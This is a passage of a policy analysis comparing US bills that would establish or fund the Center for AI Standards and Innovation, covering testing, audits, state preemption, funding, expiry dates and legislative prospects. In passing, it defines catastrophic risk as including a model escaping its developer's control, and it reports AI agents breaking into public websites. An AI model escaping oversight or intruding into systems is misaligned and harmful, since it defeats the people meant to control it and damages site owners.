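The two amendments belong together. At the $500,000 per specialist assumed earlier, $20 million would pay for 40 specialists and $100 million for 200, with nothing left for computing. But the 15 experts under the special hiring rules would cost only $7.5 million. CAISI could spend the rest on computing, contractors and ordinary federal employees, but beyond those 15 it would struggle to recruit many people who could earn far more at an AI company.

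Foushee also withdrew an amendment on AI child safety assessments.

At the same markup, the committee approved several bills that overlap with S. 3952:

- H.R. 6461 would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models, much like the documentation standards in the S. 3952 sponsors' summary.
- H.R. 9333 would create a voluntary program and a national database for reporting AI flaws and failures, close to the incident tracking that the Senate committee cut in 2024.
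- H.R. 8893 would support standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content.
- H.R. 9341 would have NIST write guidelines on preparing federal data for AI training.

No member voted against any of these four bills. The House committee has approved much of what S. 3952 covers, in separate bills, and has added some provisions that the Senate bill lacks. None of the bills at that markup would create the testbeds at the national laboratories.

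### H.R. 8516 keeps the word "safety"

Obernolte is also the lead cosponsor of the earlier and much broader *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 27 April. Its first section would establish CAISI in NIST to lead research on the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems. The section repeats that list many times, so in wording, at least, it is the closest of the current proposals to the original AI Safety Institute.

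Under the bill, CAISI's activities "may include" evaluating AI systems, so evaluations would be optional. NIST's director would have to establish the center only if Congress supplied money. The bill authorizes $10 million for fiscal year 2027 and nothing for later years, although CAISI's legal basis would last six years. NIST's director, or someone the director chooses, would head the center.

Unlike the other CAISI proposals, H.R. 8516 would require the center to follow federal rules on scientific integrity and provide a confidential, anonymous way to report violations. An employee who saw an official soften a test result for political reasons could report it anonymously. The requirement is a good idea because it would make interference riskier, though it would not guarantee that the center published the correct result.

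The House sent the bill to seven committees because it also covers subjects such as health care grants, whistleblowers, intimate images and teacher training. Each committee can delay it. The CAISI section has a much better chance of passing in a smaller bill, and H.R. 9363 roughly fits that description.

### A draft that would make CAISI a regulator

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it incorporates text from S. 3952. The draft includes nearly all of the Senate bill's functions for CAISI and corrects the name of the cybersecurity agency, which the Senate bill gets wrong. It also adds a system of compulsory private audits, with CAISI in charge.

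The audits would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. These include helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control.

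CAISI would license the auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. A developer would then hire a licensed auditor and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with another every six months.

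The auditor would report to CAISI on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. CAISI could order extra audits, revoke an auditor's license or refer a developer to the Attorney General. A developer that broke the draft's transparency rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

CAISI's own tests of models would remain voluntary, but writing binding rules and issuing licenses would make it a regulator, a role NIST has always avoided. A developer might be less willing to share an unreleased model with CAISI if the same office could use an auditor's findings to start a case against the developer.

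The draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the income without a new appropriation. The fees would give it some protection if Congress or a president tried to cut its budget.

But CAISI's legal basis would last only three years. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, the first audits would be due by 1 January 2028 and the section establishing CAISI would expire on 1 January 2030, leaving time for about four rounds of audits. A company might reasonably hesitate to build a business around licenses that could end so soon.

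The draft would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois.

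Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it. Both safety groups had endorsed S. 3952. Some Republicans also objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Cybersecurity Dive reported that other Republicans thought the regulation could undermine innovation.

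The table compares the CAISI provisions of S. 3952 with those of the three House texts.

| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | H.R. 8516 | June draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's main role | Help others develop voluntary best practices | Test advanced models and improve their security | Research ways to measure AI reliability, security and safety | Test models and license private auditors |
| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary tests by CAISI, but compulsory private audits of large developers |
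| Money authorized for CAISI | None | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $10 million, 2027 only | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Preemption of state laws | None | None | None | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| CAISI's legal basis expires | Never | After five years | After six years | After three years |
| Status | In the Senate Commerce Committee | Approved by the House Science Committee, 29–0 | Sent to seven House committees | Released for comment, then partly introduced as the FRONTIER Act |

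S. 3952 is the only one of these bills that sets no expiry date for CAISI. This is its main advantage over H.R. 9363, which is better for testing in most other respects.

### The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing to someone else

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills. H.R. 9363 deals with CAISI, and on 23 July they introduced the regulatory part as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, with four more sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act grew out of the broader draft.

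The most important change for CAISI is that it would no longer license the auditors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license them instead. None of the bill's nine sections establishes CAISI.

The sponsors also narrowed the range of companies that would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The requirement would apply to "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework.

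The act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer trained a dangerous model with fewer operations, only Congress could bring that model under the act.

A new section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would not need a technical assessment. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed, and a violation could cost $10 million a day. Before issuing a final order, the secretary would have to prepare an assessment using any relevant methods the secretary had already published. The section does not mention CAISI, though it would be an obvious office to develop those methods.

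This would be the only legal way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use a vaguely explained export control order for that purpose. That should appeal to companies worried about another directive like the one against Anthropic in June, though an administration could still try to justify such an order on other grounds.

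The two House bills fit together fairly well. CAISI would test models under H.R. 9363, and the under secretary would regulate developers under the FRONTIER Act, which would keep regulation out of NIST. But H.R. 9363 would bar the government from regulating developers using information they give CAISI, so the under secretary might be unable to act even if CAISI had good evidence that a model was dangerous. If Congress wants both bills, it should add an exception to that ban for emergency orders.

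The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state law more narrowly than the June draft, but for longer. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still pass laws on child safety, consumer protection and the use of AI. The preemption section has no expiry date of its own.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the act's preemption and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, which also endorsed S. 3952, calls the act "the most promising legislative proposal to date" for governing the risks of advanced AI. He likes that auditors could update their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

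H.R. 9925 is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The House also referred it to the Science Committee.

### Two senators want compulsory federal testing

A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government itself test AI models. Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start a testing program for the most powerful AI systems. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

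This approach solves the problem of developers that refuse testing, which S. 3952 does not address. It would also put the testing close to the national laboratories' weapons experts, though NIST is better placed to develop the methods. CAISI could supply those methods if the two departments cooperated.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents broke into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and S. 3952 later went to the same committee.

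Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on that committee, has been moving in a similar direction. In March she said she was "committed" to developing a federal AI standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argues that the government, including the national laboratories, must lead the testing of advanced models. Her October principles would also require independent audits.

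| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Cantwell's principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would check | Private auditors, some with a federal license | Department of Energy | Independent auditors, using NIST standards |
| What is compulsory | Audits of large developers' safety practices | Federal testing of the most powerful systems | An audit before the release of the most dangerous models |
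| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order | At least $1 million a day | Civil or criminal, not yet decided |
| Form | House bill | Senate bill | A set of principles |

Each of these plans would do far more than S. 3952 to make developers accept outside checks, but would also be much harder to pass, because senators would have to agree on penalties and probably on what happens to state laws.

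### Why S. 3952 has stalled

S. 3952 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since February. The reprint in March did not advance it.

The sponsors may well have enough votes in the committee. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), its 15 Republicans include Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who cosponsored the 2024 version. Those three and all the committee's Democrats would give the bill a majority if they voted for it. But Ted Cruz chairs the committee and decides which bills it considers.

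In September 2025 Cruz released his own "light-touch" framework for AI law and a draft bill for a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test AI products under looser rules. The framework could also preempt state regulation, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). A popular CAISI bill would be more useful to him as part of a deal on preemption than as a separate law, so he has little reason to hurry, whether or not he has made that calculation.

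Another route could start in the House, where leaders often pass uncontroversial bills under a procedure that limits debate, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. H.R. 9363 is a natural candidate because the committee vote on it was unanimous. The Senate could then pass it unchanged, or replace its text with that of S. 3952 and send it back to the House.

The main difficulty is finding time in Congress. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, and he warned against overly burdensome regulation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Johnson's and Trump's remarks made Congress less likely to set aside time for any AI bill, though neither man was talking about CAISI and Trump's science adviser supports writing it into law.

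In the Senate, a single objection would stop either CAISI bill from passing quickly. The bills also put CAISI in different laws under different names, and only H.R. 9363 has an expiry date, so staff would need to negotiate a common text. Reaching an agreement could take days or months, depending on whether everyone wanted one.

### Could the defense bill carry it?

The annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), is the obvious vehicle for putting CAISI into law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 act in *The NDAA*. Kraus (2026) finds in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the defense bill.

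CAISI's work on cyberattacks and weapons gives its supporters a plausible reason to use the annual defense bill, and they don't need a very strong connection to defense. The House text for fiscal year 2027, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a water projects bill and a forestry bill as two of its nine divisions.

S. 3952 is not one of those divisions, and none of their titles mentions AI or NIST. A shorter CAISI provision would fit most easily in Division I, "Other Matters", but the titles alone are not enough to tell whether it contains one. If negotiators left CAISI out, its supporters would have little chance of adding it on the floor, because leaders usually bring the final defense bill to a vote without allowing amendments.

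H.R. 9363 would be easier to attach to another bill than S. 3952 because it is short and has one subject. The Senate bill also covers prize competitions, public datasets and international coalitions, any of which could draw an objection. Its sponsors could offer only section 101, but that would leave out the testbeds. A year-end spending bill could also carry a CAISI provision, although House and Senate leaders would have to agree to it.

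### Starting again in January

If S. 3952 is not added to a larger bill, it will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027, and so will the House bills. The 29–0 vote on H.R. 9363 will also lose its legal effect. The committee in the next Congress could quickly mark up the same text, but it would have to vote again.

Both lead sponsors of S. 3952 can reintroduce it, since Young's term runs until January 2029 and Cantwell's until January 2031. Of the two cosponsors, Hickenlooper was up for election in November 2026, and Blackburn had announced a run for governor of Tennessee and would have to leave the Senate if she won. The bill does not depend on either cosponsor, but if Blackburn left, it would need other Republicans because a bill with only one Republican sponsor looks much less bipartisan.

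Control of the Senate matters most for the committee's agenda, because the majority party chairs every committee and holds most of its seats. Under a Democratic majority, Cantwell would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee again and could schedule a markup of her own bill within weeks. Cruz could still object on the Senate floor, as Republicans did in 2024, and the bill would then need 60 votes. If Republicans kept the majority, the sponsors would need the chair's cooperation, perhaps in exchange for a concession on state laws.

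A change of majority in the House would probably matter less for CAISI than for broader AI legislation, since Democrats and Republicans on the Science Committee both voted for H.R. 9363. Solender reports that Lieu privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House. Such a committee could draw attention to AI, but it might also delay a small bill while members worked on a larger one.

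Cantwell would also have to decide what to put in a new bill. If she reintroduced S. 3952 with the House's testing duties and funding, it would have a fair chance of reaching 60 votes. If she added the mandatory audits from her October principles, Republicans would probably ask in return for preemption, which two of the safety groups that endorsed S. 3952 have already opposed.
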